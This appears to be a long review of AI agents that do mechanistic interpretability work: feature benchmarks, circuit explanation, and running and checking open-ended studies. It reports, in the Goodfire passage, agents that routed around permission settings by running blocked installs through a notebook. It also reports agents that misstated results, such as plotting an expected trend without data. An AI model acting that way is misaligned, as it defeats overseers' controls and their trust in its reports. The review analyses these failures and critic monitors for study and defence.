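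Tan and colleagues conclude that agents can design contrasts that rule out bad candidates but often misinterpret the measurements. Their search records partly support this. Opus 5 directly tested the expert feature in 52 of its 60 attempts but submitted it in only 25, so its main difficulty was choosing between candidates it had already found. In 21 of Sonnet 5's attempts, by contrast, the tool returned the expert feature but Sonnet never tested it.

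Some of those rejections were reasonable, though. GPT-5.6 Sol found that the expert Portuguese feature had the same fault as Opus 5's choice: it activated at 20.96 on a Portuguese passage and 33.67 on an English text about the Portuguese language. Sol instead submitted a feature that activated at 7.04 on the Portuguese passage and not at all on the English text. On the scoring texts, Sol's feature separated Portuguese perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0). It still scored only 64.2 overall, because its Rank was 4.0.

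That Rank says more about the formula than about the feature. Sol's feature had an average position of 643, compared with 13 for the expert's, which gives

$$100\times\frac{2\times 13}{643+13}\approx 4.0 .$$

Position 643 is in the top 0.5% of the dictionary. The formula also ranks an inactive feature last, so a feature that is inactive on one of the eight texts has $131{,}072/8=16{,}384$ added to its average position, which brings the score in this task close to zero. Sol is seventh in the published ranking but would be within 1.5 points of the leader if the overall score left out Rank.

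A few lines of code could catch the most obvious of these errors by comparing a candidate feature's lowest activation on the target texts with its highest on the controls. Whenever the control activation is higher, the agent would have to justify the candidate. This check would have flagged Opus 5's Portuguese feature, but it would also have flagged the expert's feature on Sol's texts, so a person should still review the flagged cases.

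### How far to trust the benchmark

The expert features are an imperfect standard. Tan and colleagues used the scoring texts when choosing or checking most of these features, which gives the expert an advantage on selectivity. The expert features also aren't always the best available. For real-estate listings, the expert feature had a steering score of 39.4, while agents found two others that scored 90.0 and 94.4. Those two also made 32.5 and 52.5 per cent of Gemma's answers repetitive or incoherent, which the steering score doesn't penalise. The steering score also depends on a single LLM judge, and Tan and colleagues suggest adding human raters and more judges.

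The benchmark covers two layers of one model from 2024, and it accepts only one feature per concept, although a model may spread a concept over several. Its agents also know which concept they are looking for, whereas an agent searching for a behaviour that researchers have hidden in a model, as in the audits described later, must first work out what the behaviour is.

### From a wrong answer to the neurons behind it

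When the starting point is a single wrong answer, there may be no concept to write test texts about. A researcher can instead look for the neurons that influenced the answer. A common estimate of a neuron's influence is

$$I_n = a_n\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_n},$$

where $a_n$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ measures how strongly the model prefers the wrong token to the right one. This approximates how much $L$ would fall if the researcher set the neuron to zero. The approximation is reliable only for small changes, so the researcher then has to make the edit and see what happens.

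Monitor is an interface for this kind of investigation. Transluce's *Research* page lists it under 23 October 2024, the same date as its neuron labels. A user chats with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selects part of an answer. Monitor finds neurons that were active or influential there and groups them by label. The user can then describe a concept in words and strengthen or silence the neurons that match it. Choi and colleagues explain that the labels make this possible by letting software search for neurons by meaning.

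Transluce's best-known example is Llama's wrong answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Monitor found groups of active neurons with labels about Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. These neurons may have led Llama to treat the numbers as verses or dates, since verse 9:11 comes after 9:8 and 11 September after 8 September. When Transluce silenced these neurons, Llama gave the right answer.

The edit shows that these neurons together affected the answer. It is much weaker evidence that Llama was treating the decimals as verses or dates. Monitor's edits cover around 500 neurons, which could be doing several different things. The neurons' labels were also written from their strongest activations, so they may not apply to "9.11".

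The edit might also have made Llama favour shorter numbers in general, which would correct this answer for the wrong reason. Asking Llama whether 9.8 or 9.81 is larger, before and after the edit, would help check this. If the edit really improved how Llama compares decimals, its answer would stay correct. Silencing random sets of 500 equally active neurons would show how often the answer changes when neurons are chosen without using the labels.

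### Rival explanations of the same error

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to the way models split numbers into tokens. The number 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9". The survey argues that a model then compares the last tokens, and 11 is larger than 9.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, links the error to the format of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the wrong answer in the question-and-answer format every time and in the chat format 95 per cent of the time, but never in a simpler format. Copying the attention output at layer 10 from the simple format into the question-and-answer format corrected it. Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers, and the results are awkward for every explanation:

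| Pair | Question-and-answer format | After the layer 10 edit |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Correct |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | No edit needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | No edit needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | No edit needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Still wrong |

If Llama compared only the last tokens, it should get all five pairs wrong. If it read the numbers as dates, it should get 8.7 and 8.12 wrong, because 12 August is later than 7 August, and the same goes for 3.4 and 3.25. The fame of September 11 might make 9.11 a special case, but it doesn't explain the error with 10.11. There may be more than one cause, and a good explanation also has to account for the correct answers in the simple format.

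Sandoval's explanation also has problems. The edit worked on only one of the two pairs that Llama got wrong. Sandoval bases the claim of perfect repair on 1,000 successful trials, but ran Llama at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token, so repeating one prompt 1,000 times adds almost no evidence. Sandoval also claims that any eight even-numbered heads are enough to correct the answer, while no combination of odd-numbered heads works. Nothing in the architecture treats even and odd heads differently, so this result needs independent replication. It also conflicts with a statement elsewhere in the paper that the repair needs all 32 heads.

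### What stronger evidence looks like

Researchers have much better evidence for the neurons behind addition in the base version of the same Llama model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes an analysis that traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 94.6 to 23.6 per cent. This edit is about an eighteenth of the size of Monitor's, and its effect was measured by accuracy on a whole task. The result still shows only that the neurons are necessary. Damaging a skill is easier than correcting an error, because there are many ways to make a model worse.

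Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, tried to correct an error in long calculations where a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does everything else correctly. In five models, they found that a few late layers usually contribute most to the choice of sign, and identified a direction in the hidden state that represents that choice. They fixed their targets and criteria for success before looking at the test cases, and 23 of their 29 checks passed.

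In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting this direction changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in integration problems to plus. Random directions of the same size had no effect, and neither did edits at other layers. The edit left all 72 answers with a correct plus sign unchanged, but it broke answers in which a minus was correct. The direction therefore controls which sign Llama writes, but subtracting it pushes towards plus whether or not plus is right. Without the tests on answers with a correct minus, the edit would have looked like a fix.

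The same edit changed almost nothing in Phi-4, even though Agarwal and colleagues had located the sign there just as clearly and at a similar depth. It failed because about 15 of Phi-4's layers write the sign redundantly, and because the margin in favour of the model's chosen sign is much larger than in the other models. Across all the models and both types of problem, the edit changed between 4 and 93 per cent of errors. Agarwal and colleagues could not predict these differences from the location of the sign, so they had to try the edit on each model to find out whether it worked.

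## Explaining what the parts of a circuit do

A researcher can know which components matter for a task without knowing what each one does. Software has been able to locate circuits since 2023, but until recently people still did nearly all the work of explaining what the parts do. Interpretability agents now attempt this too.

### Locating a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It treats the model as a graph $G$. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge carries one component's output to a later component. ACDC works backwards from the model's output and tries removing one edge at a time, which means replacing what the edge carries with its value from a counterfactual prompt. If $H$ is the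 graph that remains so far, ACDC permanently removes edge $e$ when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau .$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the reduced model's predictions are from the full model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be greater than 17. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. On two tiny models built to run known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with counterfactual ones but found the exact circuits when it replaced them with zeros.

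Newer attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every component at once, much like the influence formula in the previous section. *MIB* compared methods for locating circuits and found that attribution methods and methods that learn which components to mask performed best. Neither kind explains what the components do, and Conmy and colleagues left that step to researchers.

### The indirect-object circuit

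The standard example shows what a finished explanation looks like. An attention head working at one token's position gives each earlier position a weight and copies information mainly from those with high weights, which it is said to attend to. To continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", GPT-2 Small has to detect that "John" is repeated and then produce the other name. Haklay and colleagues summarise the published explanation in six groups of heads (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9):

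| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, which also signals a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
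| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the probability of the name they attend to, possibly to guard against overconfidence |

A complete explanation of a head covers where in the sentence it works, what it reads and how its output affects later components. The S-inhibition heads, for example, matter mostly because they change the name movers' attention.

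### One agent, one head at a time

The agent built by Haklay and colleagues runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and investigates each component separately. It can run activation patching, view a head's attention pattern, and apply the logit lens, which turns an intermediate state directly into probabilities for the next token, much as VocabProj turns a feature's direction into token scores. Applied to a single head's output, the logit lens shows which tokens that output would favour on its own. The agent starts with attention and logit-lens results for ten prompts, and its instructions require it to run patching experiments before reaching a conclusion. Once every component has a description, Claude groups the descriptions by function without running more experiments.

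In the published trace for head 9.9, one of the name movers, the head put 0.81 of its attention on "Joseph" in a prompt where Gregory gave something to Joseph. Its output strongly favoured whichever name it attended to. The agent proposed five explanations, including a rule specific to giving, a more general rule for finding the other person, and a preference for certain positions. To distinguish between them, it wrote sentences with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), reversed the order of the names, and added a third person.

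In its final description, the agent says that after "to", the head promotes the name of the person who isn't acting, which agrees with the published role. The agent also claims that the head works only for human names, because it did not activate for companies and celestial bodies. Its claim that the head carries positional information instead of the name's identity is more doubtful. The agent bases this on patching, which did not transfer specific names, but the claim conflicts with its own logit-lens results, which gave a particular name a probability close to 1. Patching may have failed because the other name movers were still supplying the original name.

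Such an error may not affect the agent's score. The judge, GPT-5, matches each description to one of the published groups, so a description can contain a false claim and still be matched to the right group. The choice is also easy on some circuits. In the circuit for comparing years, the published groups are eight heads that find the starting year and four MLP layers that make the comparison, so a judge could match all 12 components correctly if it knew only which were heads. In the circuit for tracking which object is in which box, 40 of the 64 listed heads belong to one group, so always choosing that group would score 62.5 per cent.

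The agent agreed with the published explanations about as well as a fixed pipeline that read all its evidence once. Haklay and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't take into account the agent's tests of its hypotheses on new sentences. The published roles mostly describe behaviour on the task's own sentences, so learning that head 9.9 ignores companies can't improve the match. The starting results may also have been enough to choose the right group, so that the extra experiments added little. Scores for final answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

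### When the published answer is doubtful

When an agent's description of a component differs from the published one, the agent is not always wrong. Researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 examples of general text, and it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. That is still a strong tendency, and the original claim concerned a particular task, so the published label may be incomplete rather than wrong.

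The labels for the box-tracking circuit are harder to defend. Its largest group contains 40 "value fetcher" heads, which should attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Across 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time, and one did so 2 per cent of the time. For another head, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first 66 per cent of the time. The label may describe the group's combined effect, but it describes many of the individual heads poorly. Head 11.23 also appears in three of the circuit's four groups, so it has no single correct label for the judge to use.

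### Memory and guessing

A language model may also have memorized the published answer before it runs any experiments. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the name of the indirect-object circuit and an example sentence, then asked it to describe the circuit from memory. The printed part of its answer covers five of the six groups and places all 16 of their heads correctly, but adds two extra heads to the duplicate-token group. In its notes before the answer, Claude got the task backwards, writing that the model should predict the repeated name. This suggests it was recalling a list more than reasoning about the task. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit but named some wrong heads.

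This was easy to miss in the agent's ordinary runs. Claude never said that it recognised the task, and its scores were not perfect. Most of its descriptions also avoided the original paper's terms, although one from the fixed pipeline called head 9.9 a "name mover". Anyone running such a test should therefore ask the model what it knows about the circuit before giving it any results.

A model may guess the published explanation of a circuit without having seen it. Claude said that it did not recognise the box-tracking circuit and could not name any of its heads. It then described early heads that link each object to its box and later heads that retrieve the right object, which broadly matches the published account. Researchers have explained only a few kinds of circuit in detail, and most of the roles in them follow from what the task requires, so there are few plausible answers.

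Memorisation is also a problem in other fields that test agents on published work. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a benchmark based on astrophysics papers, reports memorisation rates below 9 per cent but warns that this is not a strict upper limit. The risk is probably greater for circuits, because the same few examples appear in many papers and tutorials.

### Adding noise to the evidence

To see whether Claude relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the tool results with a shuffled copy of themselves:

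$$\text{result shown}=(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the agent is given the true results, and at $\alpha=1$ it is given only the shuffled ones. If it took all its answers from memory, its score should be the same for every $\alpha$.

On the indirect-object task, the scores of both the agent and the fixed pipeline changed little up to $\alpha=0.7$ and then fell substantially. The fall shows that neither system simply recited the published roles, though it doesn't show that either could have worked them out without having seen them before.

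The flat part of the curve is ambiguous because the pattern can remain visible under a lot of noise. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the recipient's name. At $\alpha=0.7$, the name keeps 0.27 and the shuffling typically moves 0.63 to some other token. On a single prompt, that other token looks more important. Over ten prompts with separate shuffles, the name keeps its 0.27 while the misplaced attention goes somewhere different each time, so a careful reader could still find the rule, and someone who remembers the rule would find it even more easily.

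Giving the agent false layer and head numbers with unaltered results would also help show whether it is using its evidence or recalling a published list. If it is recalling the list, its descriptions would match the false numbers rather than the heads it tested. The agent could still recognise the task from the sentences, so a completely new task would be a stronger test.

### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output.

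They make two exchanges for each pair. One swaps the query and key weights (KQ), which determine where a head attends. The other swaps the value and output weights (OV), which determine what it writes. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\Big),$$

where each JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after the swap. Measuring both parts is necessary because name movers and negative name movers have similar attention patterns but write opposite things.

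A group of heads is coherent if its members are closer to each other than to other heads. The silhouette score measures this for each head,

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from -1 to 1, and a negative value means the head is closer to another group. The table shows the average scores, along with the rank correlation between a grouping's score and its agreement with the expert groups.

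| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent | Fixed pipeline | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | -0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | -0.08 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | -0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | -0.18 | 0.16 | -0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | -0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | -0.24 | 0.17 | -0.13 | -0.09 | 0.38 |

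Both systems group heads better than chance but usually worse than experts. The results vary a lot between runs, so the score could help a user choose among several groupings, except perhaps on Pythia, where it barely correlates with expert agreement. On the coloured objects task, even the expert groups score almost zero. We can't tell from the score whether the heads in each of those groups lack a shared function or the test fails to detect it.

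Two heads can also seem interchangeable because neither has much effect on the output. Two heads with the same function may fail the test if they are in different layers and need the hidden state in different forms. The test also doesn't check the descriptions, so an agent could group every head correctly and give every group the wrong explanation. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

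### Circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on doubtful published answers by using models whose components have functions known by construction. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 small transformers with 163 components to explain. The transformers come from an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, whose creators used a compiler to turn short programs into transformers. They then trained each transformer further to make its weights more realistic while keeping each step of the program in a known component.

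One model reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" the right output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP layer detects whether each letter is "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the results. Khan and colleagues give the agent these two components and five worked examples, but not the program.

Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), handles each component in turn:

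1. It plans an observation, writes Python code to carry it out and summarises the result.
2. It proposes one hypothesis about the component.
3. It plans and runs an intervention, such as patching, to test the hypothesis.
4. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it tries another, up to three in total.

HyVE then assigns each component one of five role tags, such as "indicator" for detecting a property or "aggregator" for summarising several positions, describes each role in words, and states what the whole model does. Two LLM judges score the written answers, and the lower score counts. The table shows results with four models running HyVE. The last two rows show human ratings for 17 components.

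| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role tag correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task description correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Hypothesis follows from observation (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Test plan is sound (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

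The tag scores are less impressive than they look. In this benchmark, 72 of the 120 MLP layers are "mappers" and 32 of the 43 heads are aggregators. A rule that always gave those two answers would be right for

$$\frac{72+32}{163}\approx 64\%$$

of the components without looking inside the model. Qwen's 67 per cent is barely better, and the best result is 15 points higher. The written descriptions are a better test of whether the agent understood a component, and even the best average is only 0.59.

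Task accuracy has a different weakness. An agent can often infer the task from the worked examples. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. Both scored 76.7 per cent on task accuracy, although Claude Code ran an intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model.

### Failures in validation

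The stronger models rarely had trouble proposing a hypothesis that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing it. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but about half of its code runs failed, often because the code mishandled array shapes or misused the software library. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were often incomplete. The counts of failed runs don't depend on anyone's judgement, but the quality ratings do. They come from a small sample, and the human raters agreed much less about test plans than about role descriptions (0.37 against 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance).

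For the model that counts "x", HyVE's planned test could not catch an error in its explanation. HyVE claimed that the attention head computes the running fraction by attending mainly to positions with an "x". It planned to replace the head's output with its average and see whether this disrupted the fraction. That can show that the head is necessary, but not which positions it attends to. The head attends equally to all the letters so far, which it must do to compute the fraction correctly. For "c, x, a", the indicator's values are 0, 1 and 0, so equal weights of 1/3 give the correct answer of 1/3, while putting most of the weight on "x" would give an answer close to 1. The judge marked HyVE's description as partly correct.

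Removing the validation stage reduced task accuracy by 14 points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Description scores fell by at most 0.07. Most of HyVE's score therefore comes from its first, untested hypotheses. A user still couldn't tell whether a particular untested description was correct, so Khan and colleagues say that nobody should accept a description without a successful causal test.

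### An arithmetic circuit in Llama

To test HyVE on a naturally trained model, Khan and colleagues used a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, $A+B+C$. Other researchers published the circuit after the reported training cutoffs of the closed models in the test, which makes memorisation less likely. Khan and colleagues established the roles of ten components themselves through interventions on 99 prompts that Llama answered correctly.

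Some of those roles are clear. Head 16.21 attends to $A$, and removing its output cuts accuracy from 100 to 19 per cent. Others are easy to misjudge. Measured with the logit lens, the MLP in layer 31 seems to favour the right answer more strongly than any other MLP, but removing it lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. Head 15.3 carries information about $C$, but two other heads can partly replace it.

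| Running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best description and task scores on the built circuits but the worst results on the real one. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's output pointed towards the answer or the component attended to a particular position. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal is large enough to show that good scores on small built circuits may not carry over to real ones.

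Claude first proposed that head 16.1 was a main route for $C$, but removing the head did not reduce accuracy. It then hypothesised that the head is a backup, and tested this by removing it together with the two stronger heads for $C$. Accuracy fell much further than when only the two stronger heads were removed. In the reference measurements, accuracy was 41 per cent without the two stronger heads and 12 per cent without all three. An agent that removed only one component at a time would have concluded that head 16.1 does nothing.

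### Circuits with hundreds of parts

A circuit made of neurons or SAE-style features can have hundreds of parts for a single prompt. Researchers draw the parts as an attribution graph, whose edges estimate how much each part influences the others, and then group parts with similar roles. Doing this by hand can take one or two hours per graph. Recent systems automate this with a fixed pipeline instead of an agent.

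*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini to label each feature and then sort the labels into groups. GPT-5 mini bases each label on five texts that activate the feature and the tokens the feature promotes. The main test uses prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, Gemma-2-2B should first identify Texas. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 such prompts.

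GPT-5 mini's input also included the prompt and the likely answers, so it could have predicted a Texas group without the labels. Steering gives better evidence, since suppressing the groups made the right answer less likely and doubling their activations made it more likely. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure, and Patel and colleagues note that their pipeline ignores each feature's layer and position. In the Llama circuit, layer and position distinguish a head that carries $A$ from one that carries $B$.

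*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by their effects instead of their labels. The system estimates which input tokens contributed to each neuron's activation and which possible next tokens the neuron promoted or suppressed, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. Language models then describe each group. On eight groups chosen by hand, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored about the same as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and the descriptions of outputs scored higher (0.81 against 0.65). The system kept the best of 20 attempts for each description.

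The researchers also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give dangerous advice about pills. They changed the activations of one group at a time and measured how often the advice was harmful. Without any change, the advice was harmful 28 per cent of the time.

| Label of group | Group set to zero | Group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
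| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label fits its results well, since switching off a safety response should make harmful advice more common. The label "medication safety deflection" implies the same effect, but switching off that group eliminated the harmful advice. Across about 150 variants of the prompt, however, harmful advice decreased as this group's influence increased, so the observations support the label while the intervention contradicts it. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" should have reduced harmful advice but doubled it. Arora and colleagues focus on the two groups with the largest effects, whose labels fit better.

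### Checking an explanation of a real circuit

An agent might report that head 12.4 of a new model is a name mover. Its record on published circuits is weak support for the claim, because it may have remembered or guessed those answers. Its record on built circuits gives an error rate only for small programs, which average about two components each, and Gemini's results show how badly that rate can mislead. Swapping head 12.4 with another suspected name mover could show that the two are interchangeable, but not that either one moves names.

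The most direct evidence comes from testing the description's predictions. If head 12.4 is a name mover, its attention should follow the recipient when the names swap places. Removing it should make the right name less likely, and patching in its output from a sentence about other people should make their names more likely. If removing it has no effect, the agent should try again with the suspected backups removed as well. The agent should run these tests on new sentences, since it may have fitted its description to the original ones.

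A reviewer also needs the log of these tests. When HyVE fails to confirm any of its three hypotheses, it keeps the last one and bases the role description on it. The final output contains only a tag and a sentence for each component, so a reviewer can't tell an unconfirmed description from a confirmed one without the log. The log may be enough for checking a single component. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that checks whole interpretability studies by running their code, which the next section covers.

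## Running an open-ended study and checking it

In an open-ended study, such as finding out how a model represents sarcasm, an agent must decide what to look for, how to measure it and when to stop. It has no list of components to work through, as it would when explaining a known circuit. Because there is also no known answer to check its conclusion against, a reviewer has to judge the whole study, including the plan and the code.

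### The brief and the workspace

*The Story is Not the Science*, by Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues, includes an outline of the prompt for a sarcasm study. It tells the agent to act as a senior interpretability researcher, specifies the model and data, and sets a goal: find the attention heads and MLP layers that reproduce the model's recognition of sarcasm. It suggests methods and sets constraints, but leaves the hypothesis to the agent. At the end, the agent must hand over:

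- a plan with the hypothesis, the method and the expected outcome
- the code
- a walkthrough that explains how to run the code
- a report with the results and conclusions.

A written plan lets a reviewer see whether the agent switched methods because another one gave a better result. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) also calls for agents to record changes to the plan and unproductive experiments. Papers usually omit these, but they show how the agent responded to unfavorable evidence.

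Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), which describes several months of agent use at an interpretability company, recommends that agents work in a Jupyter notebook. Most coding agents instead write a script, run it and read the output. A notebook holds code, results and notes in one file. It also keeps variables in memory, so the agent can load a large model once and, after an error, rerun one cell instead of the whole program. When Goodfire's agents used scripts, they tended to leave many near-identical files with names like `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`, which makes it hard to tell which file produced a result.

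Notebooks also create a security problem. When permission settings stopped Goodfire's agents from installing software through the command line, some ran the same command through the notebook. Anyone using this setup should run the agent on an isolated machine.

In an early test, Goodfire gave its agent Scribe the genomics model Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the *E. coli* genome, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found a feature that responds to ribosomal RNA genes. Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already described this feature in a preprint. Questions with known answers are useful for testing a new agent, provided it has not memorised the answers. Goodfire now sells its in-house research platform as Silico for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

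### Optimistic agents

A research agent has no equivalent of the test suite that a software agent can run to check its code, and Goodfire found its agents biased towards optimism. An agent that couldn't download a dataset might plot the trend it expected to see. Others described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", or built a write-up around the one input in a hundred that worked. Agents also mistook bugs for breakthroughs, accepting 100 per cent accuracy without checking for an error.

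Goodfire uses a second agent as a critic, which either reviews the experiment afterward or monitors it as it runs and can interrupt an attempted shortcut. In one case, GPT-5 read the transcript of a session with Claude Sonnet 4 and found an error in the code. Goodfire gives examples but no detection rates, so it's unclear how many errors the critics miss.

It also runs several agents on the same question and treats agreement between them as replication. Agents built on the same model can share a misunderstanding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups. Using different models or methods would make agreement more informative.

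### An agent that chooses the hypothesis

Mechanist, the system by Wang and colleagues that forms its own hypotheses, divides a study among four agents that pass each other files:

1. The hypothesis agent searches its database of interpretability studies and another of 43 million papers from 26 fields.
2. The experiment agent chooses from 32 methods, each with code and notes on how it tends to fail, and makes a small trial run before the full one.
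3. The verification agent traces the reported results to completed experiments, then repeats supported findings with other methods, datasets or models.
4. The iteration agent, helped by a separate review from GPT-5.4, sends faulty work back to the hypothesis or experiment stage until the results hold or the budget runs out.

To test how reliably Mechanist runs experiments, Wang and colleagues gave it the main claims of 16 published papers, without the papers themselves, and had it design and run a test of each claim. Three human experts and two LLM judges scored its work and that of Claude Code and an earlier system, AI Scientist. The experts gave Mechanist between 83 and 92 per cent on data use, design, execution and analysis, roughly 9 to 13 per cent more than Claude Code. One difference was that Mechanist used the steering method that a claim required, whereas Claude Code substituted another.

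All 16 claims in the test came from published papers, so it barely measures whether Mechanist would reject a false claim. The evidence for the quality of its hypotheses is even weaker, because only one LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored them for novelty, impact and testability.

These scores also don't cover the four discoveries that Wang and colleagues present, which rest on Mechanist's own experiments. In one experiment, Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe laboratory advice, removed every answer that GPT-4o judged unsafe, and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student chose unsafe answers to 48.6 per cent of 133 questions with pictures, compared with 18.3 per cent for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers.

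Earlier experiments on this effect, known as subliminal learning, started the teacher and the student from the same base model. The main text of the Mechanist paper names Qwen3.5-9B for both, but the appendix names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher. If the appendix is right, the usual explanation, which relies on a shared base model, may not apply. The student could also have learned from mildly bad advice that the GPT-4o filter missed. Someone could check the training logs to confirm which model was the teacher, and a laboratory-safety expert could look for bad advice in a sample of the 2,380 answers that the filter kept.

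Another discovery concerns prompts such as "James believes the final is held in Los Angeles", when the final is actually in New Jersey. In Pythia-1B, zeroing head 4.1 reduced accuracy on what James believes from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 0.71. Zeroing three other heads reduced accuracy on the facts from 0.78 to 0.21, and accuracy on what James believes rose to 1.00. Zeroing random heads had little effect, which is good evidence that these four matter.

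It's less clear that the heads are "belief heads", as Wang and colleagues call them. The model chooses between two answers, so 0.21 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing and means the model usually repeats the place in the prompt. The results would look the same if head 4.1 copied answers from the prompt and the other three suppressed copying, with no special role for beliefs. Prompts that mention Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone would help distinguish the two explanations.

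### Checking a study by rerunning it

MechEvalAgent, the evaluator that Bai and colleagues built on Claude Code and Scribe, takes the four files described above and checks them in three ways:

1. **Coherence.** It compares the plan with the user's instructions, the code with the plan, and the conclusions with the recorded results.
2. **Reproducibility.** It runs the code and looks for errors. A fresh session then repeats the study from the plan and code, without the report, so that it can't copy the results. Another agent compares the two sets of numbers and allows a difference of 5 per cent.
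3. **Generalisability.** It gets up to three attempts to find a new model or new data on which the finding holds. If the study proposes a method, it also tries the method on a similar task.

The checklist has 23 yes-or-no items. MechEvalAgent evaluates each project three times, and a project passes an item only if it passes all three times. Bai and colleagues applied it to ten replications and ten open-ended studies by agents, and to ten repositories written by people. Of the 30 projects, 93 per cent failed at least one reproducibility item and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence item, most often because the study reported no measure of uncertainty. Only 10 per cent failed on generalisability, where a single successful example is enough to pass.

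### An ablation that never ran

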